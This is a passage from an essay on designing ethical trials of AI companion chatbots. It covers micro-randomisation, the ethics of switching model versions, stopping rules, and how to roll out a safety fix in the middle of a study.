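$A_t$ is 1 if the app sends a suggestion, $I_t$ is 1 if the person can receive one (someone driving can't), and $Y_{t+1}$ is the number of steps the person takes afterward. The effect of a suggestion can change over the trial, for instance if people start ignoring them. The method compares people with themselves as well as with others, so it needs fewer participants. Klasnja and colleagues calculate that 43 would be enough to detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, even if they were available only half the time.

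The outcome has to appear before the next randomisation, or at least soon after the current one. In *Personalizing digital mental health* (2026), people rated their mood three hours after a therapy message. A similar trial could randomise each evening whether Nora's chatbot suggests that she call a friend, and record whether she does. But her loneliness on Friday reflects the previous weeks, so the researchers could not attribute it to what the chatbot did on Thursday. The design also suits some features, such as warmth, less well than others. If the researchers randomised warmth every evening, the chatbot would seem moody, which is a different treatment from a consistently warm or cool one.

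Researchers also cannot assume that short-term benefits add up to long-term ones. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people felt better straight after talking to a warm version than after talking to a cold one, by about 2.5 points on average. After a month, the two groups did not differ in emotional health. A micro-randomised trial of mood would have favoured the warm version without showing that the benefit did not last.

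Researchers can use different designs at different stages of a study. *Evaluating and Optimizing Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions in a Digital Mental Health Intervention* (2025) describes a planned four-week, two-group trial of Wysa, a mental health app, followed by 12 weeks of micro-randomisation. A team studying AI companions might reverse the order, using a small micro-randomised trial to choose between features, then a larger trial of several months to test whether the chosen feature reduces loneliness.

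### The ethics of switching people

Hargreaves and colleagues distinguish research in which someone provides a treatment mainly to study it from research on a treatment that people will get anyway. The same distinction applies to assigned switching. If OpenAI is going to replace a model regardless, randomising the date takes nothing from users that they would have kept. If researchers run the companion themselves, the switch happens only because of the study. They may not know whether the old or the new version is better for people, which is the usual justification for assigning treatments by chance. But they may well expect the switch itself to hurt, and not knowing which version is better doesn't justify that harm. They would have to argue that the expected distress is mild and brief, that participants have agreed to it, and that the findings would help the far larger number of people whose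 chatbots change without their consent. This argument seems defensible when people have had the companion for four weeks, but much harder to defend when it has been someone's partner for two years.

Every trial that supplies a companion also has to take it away or hand it over at the end. Kirk and colleagues gave participants a button that ended the session and alerted the researchers, and people used it only for technical problems. They also held weekly debriefs and a longer one at the end, and 93% of participants said they had enjoyed the study. Still, of the people who chose to say goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions. This suggests that a trial should avoid ending with a cold version where possible. In the four-group example, the researchers could let everyone choose either version for a few weeks after the final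 survey and keep a copy of their chats. If participants know about this in advance, they may mind the switch less, so the trial will probably underestimate the switch's negative effects, but that is acceptable for the sake of treating participants decently.

The researchers should also decide beforehand what would make them stop. In STAMPEDE, an independent committee reviewed the results against thresholds fixed in advance. At the second review, a drug had to cut the rate of treatment failure to 92% of the control group's rate or less. Celecoxib, an anti-inflammatory drug, had reached 98%. The trial's leaders had rehearsed several possible outcomes and drafted new information sheets for patients, so they could stop assigning people to celecoxib on the afternoon of the decision. A companion trial could use similar rules for severe distress or talk of self-harm, with a clinician contacting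 anyone whose answers pass a set level. The researchers should be slower to stop because a version looks beneficial. *Issues in applying multi-arm multi-stage methodology to a clinical trial* warns that many trials that stop early for benefit appear to do so when chance has made the results look unusually good.

Some participants may want to keep using a version that the researchers have stopped. A few men in STAMPEDE chose to stay on celecoxib, and five were still taking it three months later. There was no clear evidence that the drug was harming them. Chatbot users could have the same choice if the stopped version is no better than the alternative, but not if it is dangerous.

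The hardest case is a safety fix that arrives in the middle of a trial. Suppose that in week five the researchers learn that the old version responds badly to people who disclose self-harm, and that the new version does not. The difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini in Keeman and Keeman's test shows that this could easily happen. A clean comparison is not a good enough reason to leave hundreds of people with the old version as it is. The right response depends on where the fix is:

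- If it is a filter outside the model, the researchers can add it to every group on the same day. They are then comparing the old version plus the filter with the new version plus the filter, and they record the date of the change.
- If it is part of the new model, they can send conversations that show signs of crisis to that model in every group and leave the rest alone. This keeps most of the comparison, but it changes the conversations in which people may depend on the chatbot most.
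- If neither will work, they have to close the old-version group and move its members to the new version. The results up to that day remain a fair comparison. After it, these people have become a second switched group, one week later than the first.

Researchers should state in the protocol which of these they will do, and should tell participants before they join that their companion may change for safety reasons.
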